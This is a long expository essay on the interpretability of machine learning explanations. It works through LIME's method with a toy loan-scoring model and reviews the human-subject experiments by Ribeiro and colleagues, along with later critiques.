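# What makes an explanation of a machine learning model interpretable to people

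## The difference between an accurate explanation and an interpretable one

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into an output using a rule that no person wrote by hand. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in that rule, called weights or parameters, until the program's outputs fit a large set of past examples. The inputs may be facts about a loan applicant or the pixels of an X-ray, and the output may be a score, a label or a decision.

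People affected by a model's decision, or responsible for it, often want to know the reasons for it. Sometimes nobody can tell them, because the trained rule is too complex to read or its owner keeps it secret. Such a model is called a black box. An explanation is what someone shows a person to account for a model's output, such as a list of the facts that influenced it or the patch of an X-ray that decided the result. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, defines the term so broadly that an explanation need be neither correct nor intelligible, and lists correctness and intelligibility as separate requirements.

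An explanation's correctness is usually called fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the model does. An explanation is interpretable if it helps a person understand the model. Researchers broadly agree on what fidelity means, if not on how to measure it, but they don't agree on what interpretability means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers routinely described their models as interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas.

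### A loan model small enough to read

In the United States a creditor who turns down a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take those notices as their test case for explanations of black-box models. An invented lender can stand in for the real ones. It records three yes/no facts about each applicant, as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

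- a: income of at least 40,000
- b: no missed payment
- c: two years in the job

Its model computes the score

f = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.2b + 0.2ab

and the lender approves the loan at 0.6 or more. The product ab equals 1 only when a and b both hold, so the last term is a bonus for applicants who have the income and the clean record together.

| Income at least 40,000 (a) | No missed payment (b) | Score f | Decision |
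|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 | approved |
| yes | no | 0.5 | refused |
| no | yes | 0.4 | refused |
| no | no | 0.2 | refused |

The lender asks applicants about their time in the job, but the model doesn't use the answer, so four rows cover all eight possible applicants.

The table is a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour in general. A local explanation is meant to hold only for one case and cases close to it. Suppose Ana earns 50,000 and has missed a payment, and the model scores her at 0.5. With a clean record she would have scored 0.9 and got the loan. Ben earns 30,000 and has also missed a payment. A clean record would have raised his score from 0.2 to 0.4, and the lender would still have refused him. "The missed payment decided it" is therefore a correct local explanation for Ana and an incorrect one for Ben, although the same formula scored them both. Researchers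 use the term counterfactual for a case with one or more inputs changed to see whether the output changes, such as Ana's application with a clean record. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes the general point that an input that matters a great deal to the model overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

The loan model needs no separate explanation because its formula is one line long. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call this approach model-based interpretability. The developer restricts the model to a form that people can read, which sometimes makes its predictions worse. The alternative is post hoc explanation, in which someone extracts information from a finished model without changing its predictions. One post hoc method shows people a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one.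 Another, feature attribution, gives each input a weight for its share in the output. The division is now standard enough that an international technical specification, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), has separate chapters for post hoc methods and for "inherently interpretable components".

A model's type alone does not make it readable. Lipton points out that a weighted sum with enough terms, or a decision tree (a branching series of questions) with enough branches, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a case study in which screeners who worked with a model's risk predictions were often confused when an explanation used factors with no clear bearing on risk. It concludes that even simple models can puzzle the people who use them.

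### Accurate about the world, accurate about the model

"Accurate" has two senses in this subject that are easily confused. A model is accurate when its outputs match the world, for example when the applicants it scores highly repay their loans. An explanation is accurate when it matches the model. Phillips and colleagues call these decision accuracy and explanation accuracy, and Murdoch and colleagues call them predictive and descriptive accuracy. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) calls them reliability and faithfulness.

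The accuracy of an explanation doesn't depend on whether the model's prediction was right. If Ana would have repaid her loan in full, the model was wrong about her, but "the missed payment decided it" is still an accurate account of why it scored her as it did. If Ben would have defaulted, the model was right about him, but a letter attributing the decision to his short time in the job would still be inaccurate.

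Confusing the two senses can do harm. Lipton retells the case of a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients had in fact died less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A faithful explanation of the model would show that asthma lowered the estimate. A hospital that took this as a fact about asthma, and used the model to decide whom to treat first, would withdraw the care that had kept those patients alive. Oh and Jin argue more generally that good predictions show that a model's outputs match what happens, and a faithful explanation shows what the model relies on, but even if both were perfect, they would not show that the model reaches its answer through the process that produces the outcome in the world.

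By an accurate explanation, researchers usually mean one with high fidelity, also called "faithfulness" and sometimes "completeness", as Shanklin and colleagues note. Fidelity can be measured in different ways. Suppose an explanation names a few inputs as the ones that mattered. One common test keeps only those inputs and checks that the model's score holds up. Another removes them and checks that the score falls. If a lender approves anyone with either a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both, the explanation "your income" passes the first test because income alone secures the loan. It fails the second because the guarantor secures the loan anyway. Shanklin and colleagues prove that tests of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute the disagreement to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, and they want whoever picks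 a test to justify it by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

### Faithful but unreadable, clear but false

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) observe in *Explaining Explanations* that anyone can give a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network by revealing all its parameters and mathematical operations. Their example is ResNet, a widely used image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters, which performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. Reading one parameter a second, day and night, would take about 19 months. Checking the arithmetic for a single picture at the same pace would take more than 300 years. After all that, the reader would have a complete and accurate description of the network but still have no idea why it mistook a wolf for a dog.

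A full printout of a large network is hard to understand because of the network's size and the printout's units, not because it discloses everything. The full printout of the loan model is just the one-line formula, which most people can follow with a little patience. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes such a readable model as its own explanation, both faithful and simple. For large models, faithfulness and simplicity conflict, and people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

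It is just as easy to give a clear explanation that is inaccurate. Suppose that Ana changed jobs last year and the lender writes to her: "We refused your application because you have been in your job for less than two years." She would understand this reason and probably find it plausible, but it is false, because c does not enter the score. If she applies again after two years in the job, with the missed payment still on file, the model will score her at 0.5 again. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which people are shown the unmodified input as the "explanation". Ana would get back her own application form, which she could easily understand but which would teach her nothing about the model.

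Researchers call an explanation plausible when people find it convincing, whether or not it is accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, warns that a fluent, persuasive explanation can misrepresent the computation that produced the output and so hide the model's faults. Gilpin and colleagues cite a warning that human judges strongly prefer simpler descriptions, so researchers who rely on their ratings may build persuasive systems rather than transparent ones. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose that experts review explanations blind, with negative controls mixed in. They cite a heart-disease study in which biologists judged a method's findings alongside randomly chosen ones. If reviewers also find convincing stories in the random items, their approval is weak evidence for the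 method's findings.

Most explanations that lenders or doctors would use fall somewhere between the printout and the false letter. The survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) divides fidelity into soundness, or truth to the model, and completeness, or enough information to compute the output. "The missed payment decided it" is sound in Ana's case but far from complete, because she could not work out her score from it or learn that a clean record would not have helped her if her income had been lower. The same survey counts an explanation as interpretable if it is unambiguous and compact. By that standard, the false letter about her job is interpretable. A critic could fairly object that the letter only makes Ana feel that she understands the model, and that a definition of interpretability must above all distinguish this feeling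 from understanding. Gilpin and colleagues instead tie interpretability to what a particular reader knows and the vocabulary that reader understands. This explains why the printout fails, but not what a person should know or be able to do after an explanation has worked.

### Two meanings of "pathway"

The idea that a person should understand the pathway from inputs to outputs is ambiguous. It can mean understanding how the outputs depend on the inputs, that is, which facts raise the score, which lower it, and which make no difference. It can also mean understanding the steps the model carries out in between.

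One programmer might write the loan model as the formula, so that the computer multiplies and adds. Another might store the four scores in a table and have the computer look up the right row. Both programs give every applicant the same score, so the score depends on income and missed payments in the same way in each, but a description of the steps would be quite different. Someone outside the lender could discover how the score depends on the inputs by changing them and watching the score, but could not tell from this which program was running.

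In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) use the word "process" in their definition of an explanation to mean how a decision depends on its inputs, rather than the steps of the computation. They write that explaining an AI system's decision does not require knowing the flow of bits, just as an explanation from a person does not require knowing the signals passing through neurons. Gilpin and colleagues, by contrast, compare one kind of explanation to a program's execution trace, which records what the program did at each step.

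There are three influential views of what makes an explanation interpretable. Ribeiro and colleagues say it should give a qualitative understanding of how the inputs relate to the response. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say it should describe which inputs mattered, in terms a person can interpret. The third view is that understanding a model means being able to predict it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) turns this idea into a test of explanations. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

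## Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin: a qualitative understanding of inputs and response

Ribeiro and colleagues defined interpretability in the paper that introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME explains a single output of any model with a short list of weighted inputs. They write that an explanation must be interpretable, meaning that it should "provide qualitative understanding between the input variables and the response".

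They illustrate this with a model that predicts flu. A doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. She learns which symptoms mattered, in which direction and roughly how strongly, though she could not recompute the model's output from the list. She can then compare this with what she knows about flu before acting on the prediction.

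The paper doesn't define "qualitative" further, but its examples fit the idea of knowing the direction and rough weight of each input's effect. For the loan model, a qualitative understanding would be something like "income and a clean record both raise the score, though income raises it more, and time in the job makes no difference". Someone who knew only this could not work out that Ana scored 0.5.

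The weights allow a rough calculation of how deleting words will change a prediction. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post by the method's developers, explains why a model gave a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP", which have nothing to do with religion, had weights of 0.14 and 0.12. When the developers deleted both words, the probability fell to about 0.31, which is 0.57 minus the two weights.

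### Whose understanding, and of which inputs

Ribeiro and colleagues attach three conditions to their definition, the first of which concerns the user's limits. Like Lipton, they argue that not every weighted sum is readable, because nobody can be expected to understand why a model made a prediction if hundreds or thousands of inputs contributed significantly to it.

The second condition is that people can understand the inputs in the explanation, which may therefore have to differ from the inputs the model uses. Many language models represent each word as an embedding, a long row of numbers that means nothing to people. An explanation that gave each number a weight could be useless even if it were short. The explanation should use words instead, or, for a picture, patches of similar pixels rather than the colour values of single pixels.

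Third, whether an explanation is interpretable depends on its audience. A machine learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on one another, while a layperson may be more comfortable with a few weighted inputs. People who like the same kind of explanation also differ in how long an explanation they will tolerate. The workshop paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050.

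These conditions make interpretability depend on the reader, as does the view of Gilpin and colleagues. The definition includes no test of whether a given reader has reached the required understanding, although the 2016 paper also reports experiments with people.

### Local fidelity as a separate requirement

The definition of interpretability does not require an explanation to be true, so the false letter about Ana's job could satisfy it. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore list a second essential criterion, local fidelity, which means that the explanation must match how the model behaves near the case being explained.

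Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ask only for local fidelity because complete fidelity often requires a full description of the model, and they regard finding a simple explanation that holds across a complex model as an unsolved problem. A simple explanation of the model's behaviour around one case is more feasible.

To check LIME on this criterion, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used models whose workings they could see. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words, then counted how many of the words that mattered appeared in LIME's explanations. On average, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them. This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant inputs in a simple text model. It is weaker evidence about the weights, which the test did not score, and about models too complex for anyone to know which inputs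 matter.

### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME alters the input many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results, without using the model's internals. The *LIME* post uses the sentence "I hate this movie" as an example. For a model that judges whether a review is positive, these are the steps.

1. The developer restates the case x in units that a person recognises. The result, x′, is a row of ones and zeros that marks which units are present. Here the units are words, whatever the model itself uses.
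2. LIME makes variants by leaving out units at random, such as "I hate movie" or "I this movie". It also chooses at random how many units to keep.
3. It translates each variant z′ back into the form that the model accepts, z, and records the model's output f(z).
4. It gives each variant a proximity weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original case. An unchanged copy has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the variant departs further from the original. The constant σ, called the kernel width, sets how quickly it falls.
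5. It fits a simple model g to the recorded outputs, with close variants counting for more than distant ones. The weights in g are the explanation.

For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. For tabular data such as a loan application, it keeps some of the applicant's values and replaces others, as Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) describe in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants.

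The whole procedure aims at a single objective:

ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ], over all g in G

G is the family of simple models that the developer allows, for example all weighted sums or all decision trees. L measures how badly g matches the model f in the neighbourhood that π defines, and Ω measures how complex g is. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the g for which the total is smallest, and that g is the explanation ξ(x). In the 2016 paper G contains weighted sums, and L is the weighted squared loss:

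L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

LIME squares the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's for each variant, multiplies it by the variant's proximity weight, and adds up the results. To limit complexity, Ribeiro and colleagues have the developer pick a number K. Ω is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, so an explanation with K set to 10 can mention at most ten words.

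Finding the best K words exactly would mean comparing every possible selection, and there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten words from a 200-word review. LIME instead uses a shortcut that the paper calls K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights. When the penalty is large enough, every weight is zero. As the penalty is reduced, inputs gain nonzero weights, usually the most useful first. K-Lasso selects K inputs this way, then discards the penalised weights and computes new ones by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 variants, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

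### The loan model in two facts and in one

The loan model has only eight possible applicants, so this can be done by hand, without sampling. Suppose for now that all eight have equal weight, which makes the result the same for every applicant. Suppose also that g may include a constant term. The 2016 paper's formula has no such term, but later descriptions include one, such as that in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems.

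With K = 2 the best fit is

g = 0.15 + 0.4a + 0.3b

and with K = 1 it is

g = 0.3 + 0.4a

| Income at least 40,000 (a) | No missed payment (b) | Model's score | Two-fact version | One-fact version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| yes | no | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| no | yes | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| no | no | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The weight of 0.4 on income is the average score of applicants who have the income (0.7) minus the average of those who don't (0.3). The weight on the clean record is calculated the same way. Time in the job gets a weight of zero, so raising K to 3 would not change the explanation.

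The two-fact version differs from the model's score by 0.05 in every row. Each row stands for two of the eight applicants, so the summed squared error is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. For the one-fact version it is 0.20. If LIME had kept the clean record instead of income as its single fact, the error would have been 0.34.

The one-fact version gives a reader only one thing to remember, that income matters most on average, and this is true. But it leaves out missed payments. Ana should score 0.7 under this version, above the 0.6 she needs, yet the lender refused her. The two-fact version puts every applicant on the correct side of the threshold. It also provides the qualitative understanding that the definition describes, because it gives the right inputs with the right signs and in a sensible order.

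Neither version shows that income and a clean record interact. In the two-fact version, a clean record adds 0.3 for everyone, but in the model it adds 0.4 for Ana, who has the income, and 0.2 for Ben, who doesn't. The 0.3 is an average that applies to no actual applicant. However many inputs K allows, a weighted sum can't express the bonus for having both unless someone adds "income and clean record together" as a separate input.

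In their workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues use LIME to explain why a neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together make the sentence positive. A reader who looked at each weight separately could conclude that the network treats "bad" as positive on its own.

### A measure of complexity, "as opposed to interpretability"

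Ribeiro and colleagues call Ω a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability", and for a weighted sum it depends only on the number of non-zero weights. LIME thus minimises a combination of mismatch and length, with length standing in for the reader's understanding, which isn't in the formula.

Length is a reasonable stand-in for interpretability up to a point, since nobody can take in a thousand weights, but two explanations of the same length can differ greatly in what they convey. Suppose the lender's database stores the clean record under the label "DLQ24 = 0" and the explanation uses that label. K and the error stay the same, but Ana can no longer understand the explanation. In the 2016 paper's newsgroup example, LIME's explanation features the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Any other three words would be just as complex under Ω, but a reader has to recognise these as parts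 of a message header to see that the model relies on something irrelevant.

Ribeiro and colleagues could answer that human judgement enters earlier, when a developer chooses the units, the family G and the limit K. They do say that LIME builds interpretability into both the choice of representation and the optimisation. This is a fair reply, but LIME can then be only as interpretable as those choices make it, and the optimisation cannot detect a bad choice. In the 2016 paper, they use a constant K and leave other values to future work.

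The workshop paper also allows a soft limit, which penalizes each extra input instead of forbidding it. In the loan example, the summed squared error is 0.52 with no facts, 0.20 with income alone and 0.02 with both facts. The two-fact version is best with a penalty of 0.1 per fact, and the one-fact version is best with a penalty of 0.25. Somebody has to choose between those penalties, and the squared error doesn't measure how much effort Ana needs to take in a second fact.

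### Limits that the authors admit

The choice of units restricts what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. LIME would explain this by greying out patches of the picture, but the sepia tone runs through the whole picture, so no set of patches can convey the reason for the label.

A weighted sum may not be able to explain a model faithfully if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the fit on the variants and showing the user the result. The 2026 energy study does something similar with R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. On the loan model, R² is 0.96 for the two-fact version and 0.62 for the one-fact version, so a reader who saw both values would have reason to avoid the shorter version. But the two-fact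 version also misses the interaction, and a reader would be unlikely to notice that from R².

Explanations of two different cases can also conflict without either being wrong, as Ana's and Ben's would about the missed payment. Ribeiro and colleagues call this a challenge for explaining black boxes in general. They also accept that some settings may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may therefore be unacceptable there.

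In *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, November 2016), they raise a further objection to their own method, which is that readers can't tell where a LIME explanation stops applying. It may be faithful locally, but it doesn't show how far the local region extends or where within it the fit is poor. They propose using if-then rules, called anchors, instead. For Ana, an anchor would be "if there is a missed payment, the lender refuses the loan". This holds for every applicant with a missed payment, and it is clear to whom it applies. In simulated tests on income and hospital data, the rules matched the model more often than LIME's weighted sums did when both covered the same share of cases. The tests involved no human readers, and the data suited rules well, since a few simple ones described most of what the models did.

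### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

LIME remains one of the standard methods. Knab and colleagues counted 21,343 papers that cited the original paper by January 2025, and *XAI-Arena* (2026) includes it among five explanation methods in wide practical use. But *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that SHAP was the most common method in its field, with 17 studies, followed by the image method Grad-CAM with seven. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory. One version of SHAP is LIME with a particular set of proximity weights and no complexity penalty, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

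Most recent criticism concerns the neighbourhood, meaning which variants LIME creates and how heavily it weights each one. Sarpong and Commey argue that locality involves more than geometry, because whoever sets the proximity weights assumes that certain altered cases fairly represent situations close to the one being explained. A different assumption can produce a different explanation.

Ana's case shows how easily this happens. So far all eight applicants have counted equally. LIME can instead give more weight to those who resemble her, with D² as the number of facts on which they differ from her. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default kernel width as ¾√n, where n is the number of inputs, or about 1.30 for three facts.

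| Kernel width σ | Proximity weight after one change | Weight of income | Weight of clean record | One-fact version names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | income |
| 1.30 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.33 | income |
| 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.38 | missed payment |

At the default width, a one-fact explanation of Ana's refusal would include only her income, which counted in her favour. At half that width, it would include the missed payment, which was the reason she was refused. The narrower width is clearly better here, but anyone can see that only because the model is a one-line formula, whereas the developer of a real black box has no such formula to check against.

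Amoukou and Brunel ran a comparable test on real data in *Regional Explanations* (2026). They trained a model on a German data set of 1,000 credit applicants with 20 variables each and computed LIME's weights. When they halved the kernel width and computed the weights again, one in five changed sign. A changed sign means that a fact that had counted for the applicant now counts against them, so a reader could not rely on even the direction of the effect, which is the least a qualitative understanding should include. The figure may exaggerate the harm to a reader, because weights close to zero change sign easily and a short explanation would leave many of them out.

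Amoukou and Brunel also tested LIME on a model they built that switches between two formulas depending on the value of one variable. LIME gave weight to a variable that the model did not use for the cases being explained. They think this problem is common in tabular data, where outputs often jump from one category to another, and they are unsure what a linear approximation means across such a jump. They have an interest in the comparison because they offer a competing method, but the test is simple and they knew the correct answer in advance.

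LIME's random sampling can also make its explanations unstable. The 2016 paper describes LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant variants get little weight, but later studies cited by Amoukou and Brunel found that two runs on the same case and model could give different explanations. The amount of variation depends on the task. In the energy study, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, LIME's explanations barely changed between runs when the model was detecting faults, but varied more when a neural network predicted energy use, especially for buildings near the border between two types.

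The name "LIME" also covers rather different procedures. In their 2016 fidelity tests, Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 variants and explanations of at most ten words. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 200 variants, a kernel width of 0.1 and ridge regression. Ridge regression shrinks weights but doesn't normally set any to zero, so every input gets a weight unless someone trims the list afterwards. This removes the limit of K inputs, which the original formula included for the sake of human readers. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report such choices alongside the explanations, and they provide a ten-item checklist.

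Other researchers have tried to fix the method. *ABLE* (2025) notes that the quality of the fit depends heavily on the sampled points, so several variants of LIME sample differently. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* samples closer to the case and replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible formula. This version matched the model better than standard LIME and varied less, although a more flexible formula may be harder to read. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) observes that most of this work has focused on the choice of surrogate.

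Knab and colleagues list nearly 50 variants of LIME. They found no agreed standard for comparing them, no public code for half of them, and many papers that tested a new version only against the original. By their classification, about a quarter address whether people can interpret the result. The others deal with locality, fidelity, stability or computing time.

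## How Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people understood

The 2016 paper reports six experiments on whether LIME's explanations are useful. Three are computer simulations and three involve people, but only one involved asking participants how the model works.

### Simulations without people

One simulation measures how many of the relevant words LIME recovers from book and DVD reviews. This tests fidelity, and LIME would have scored just as well if nobody could read its explanations.

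In the other two simulations, a program simulated the user. Ribeiro and colleagues first marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words from the review changed it. The program classified each prediction from the explanation alone, by removing the marked words and checking whether LIME's weighted sum still gave the same answer. It was more accurate with LIME than with three rival methods, for every kind of model they tried.

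They then added ten artificial words that correlated with one answer in the training data but with neither in the test data. They trained pairs of models that did equally well on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. The program had to pick the better model by checking which one relied less on the added words. Over 800 runs, it chose most accurately with LIME, especially when a procedure called submodular pick selected the reviews to show. Submodular pick looks for a few reviews whose explanations together cover the most influential words without repeating each other.

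Unlike a person, a simulated user doesn't misread weights or lose patience, and this one started with a list of the words to distrust. The simulations show that the explanations contain the information needed for the task, but not whether a person can extract it.

### Choosing between two classifiers

The first human experiment used two classifiers trained to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism. One learned from the raw messages and the other from a cleaned version, from which the researchers had removed many words that wouldn't help classify other texts, such as those in message headers. On held-out newsgroup messages, the raw classifier scored 94.0 per cent and the cleaned one 88.6. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested both on 819 web pages about each subject, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. The raw classifier scored 57.3 per cent and the cleaned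 one 69.0, so anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-out messages would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

The participants were crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each saw six documents, with six words from each classifier's explanation side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each of the four settings had 100 people. The explanations came from either LIME or a "greedy" method, which removes influential words until the prediction changes, and the documents were either random or chosen by submodular pick.

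People did well in all four settings, and best with LIME and chosen documents. But every setting included explanations, so the experiment can't show how people would have done with the documents and predictions alone. *Two4Two* (2021) criticizes the 2016 paper and others like it for showing that a method can work without comparing it with a simpler alternative. People also did well with the greedy method, which lists words without showing how much each contributed, so the weights that LIME adds may have mattered less here than seeing the words.

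### Removing bad words

The second experiment asked crowd workers to improve the raw classifier. Each worker saw explanations of ten documents, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Ten workers in the first round produced ten classifiers. Five new workers then worked on each of those ten, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the third round. Each worker took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three workers who contributed to each final classifier spent just under 11 minutes in total.

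Accuracy on the web pages rose, and the classifiers became more alike. Workers removed about 200 words per path when the documents were chosen by submodular pick, compared with 157 when they were chosen at random. Of the 200 words, 174 were selected for removal by at least half of the workers, and 68 by all of them.

This is impressive as engineering, because the workers made the classifier better at handling web pages they didn't know existed. But Ribeiro and colleagues describe the workers as judging words by their meaning. A worker could strike out "Posting" just by knowing that it has nothing to do with religion, without knowing which way the word pushed the classifier or what the classifier would do with the next message. The high agreement among the workers fits this reading, since people who share a language will mostly agree on which words are about religion.

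### Wolves, huskies and snow

In their third and best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When they ran it on 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

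The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the classifier labelled a husky, and a husky in snow, which it labelled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that contributed to each prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the students' answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

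| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The question about how the classifier worked comes closest to testing the definition. A student who says "it looks for snow" has named the input that matters and the direction of its effect, which is a good part of a qualitative understanding. Before seeing the explanations, even the students who mentioned snow also offered other guesses, but afterwards they were much more certain.

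The question about trust is harder to interpret. Distrust was the right answer, but the experiment included no good classifier, so an explanation that made people suspicious of everything would have scored equally well. People can also understand what is wrong with a classifier and still trust it. After the explanations, only two students failed to mention snow, while three still trusted the classifier, so at least one student mentioned snow and trusted the classifier anyway. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in pilot studies for a later experiment, people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

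Another weakness is that the same students answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, and no comparison group did so without seeing explanations. Some of the 13 extra mentions of snow might have come from a second look at the pictures, or from students taking the repeated question as a hint. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the sample is small but don't discuss the missing comparison group.

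### From doing the task to understanding the model

Doing a task well is the weakest evidence that people understood the model when they could rely mostly on common knowledge. Everybody knows that a message header isn't theology and that snow isn't part of a wolf, so people who see such an input in an explanation can tell that something is wrong without learning more about the model. The loan model uses income and missed payments, which people would expect a lender to consider, so a reader who checked Ana's explanation for silly reasons would find none. That reader might still not know that a clean record would have got Ana the loan, or that it would not have helped Ben.

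The faults were also easy to see. The researchers had built the husky classifier to have one flaw, which involved a large part of the picture. The text classifier judged messages by their individual words, so a list of words was a natural way to describe it. Both models are now ten years old, and the results don't show how well a short list of words would explain a model that responds to word order and context.

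Ribeiro and colleagues can reasonably defend their tests because practitioners face the same tasks. They must choose between models, clean up data and notice when a high accuracy figure is misleading. The 2016 paper cites a medical data set in which the patient's identification number predicted the diagnosis. A list of influential inputs would expose this at once, but it would be hard to spot from the raw data and predictions. The paper also cites an earlier study in which people looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes without noticing serious problems in the data. That study partly makes up for the missing comparison in the classifier experiments, though its participants had a different task. If the purpose is to catch faults like these, it hardly matters whether the people who catch them understand anything else about the model.

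Colin, Fel and colleagues later repeated the husky experiment with controls the original lacked. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), they report results from 242 people, split into groups so that nobody saw the pictures both with and without explanations. They replaced the question about trust with a prediction test. People studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new ones without help, and did this three times. The model was wrong on half of the pictures, so being able to tell wolves from huskies didn't help people predict its answers.

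In the last round, people who had seen no explanations predicted correctly 62.9 per cent of the time. Those who had studied with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of the image, reached 84.1 per cent. Another group saw sham explanations, which highlighted eye-catching regions without reference to the model, and scored 61.4 per cent. This rules out the possibility that coloured maps help merely by holding people's attention. With three of the six methods tested, people did better than the no-explanation group by a statistically significant margin. Colin and colleagues call this consistent with the 2016 result, and it is good evidence that highlighting can reveal a flaw like reliance on snow. LIME was not among the six methods, so the result doesn't vindicate it in particular.

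The benefit may not extend to less obvious flaws. Sixt and colleagues point out that earlier experiments mostly used a single, simple bias such as the background. They drew abstract animals made of blocks and trained a model that relied mainly on the position of the legs, but also on colour and, to a lesser extent, on the shape of the blocks. Then 240 people judged which attributes affected the model's output. A comparison group saw only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by that output. People who saw explanations based on automatically discovered "concepts" did worse than the comparison group. People who saw counterfactual pictures did about as well overall, although they identified some attributes more accurately. The study did not test LIME either, but it shows that sorted examples alone can be hard to improve on, and the 2016 experiments did not include that comparison.

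Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, raise another objection, this time to the husky explanation itself. LIME tests a patch by painting it over with its average colour, but a patch of snow painted off-white still looks like snow, so the model may barely react. They therefore doubt LIME's results for snow in a husky photograph. However, they tested the standard Inception network, not the classifier built for the 2016 experiment. In that experiment, the 60 additional photographs had shown independently that the classifier relied on snow, so the students who said so were right. The objection does count against relying on LIME where no such check is available.

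### Anchors and a change of test

By November 2016 the same researchers had begun to describe the aim differently. In *Nothing Else Matters*, they put people's ability to accurately predict a model's behaviour at the core of interpretable machine learning. In April 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published *Anchors*, which tested their if-then rules with people. They argue that people who think they know what a model will do, but are often wrong, can hardly claim to understand it.

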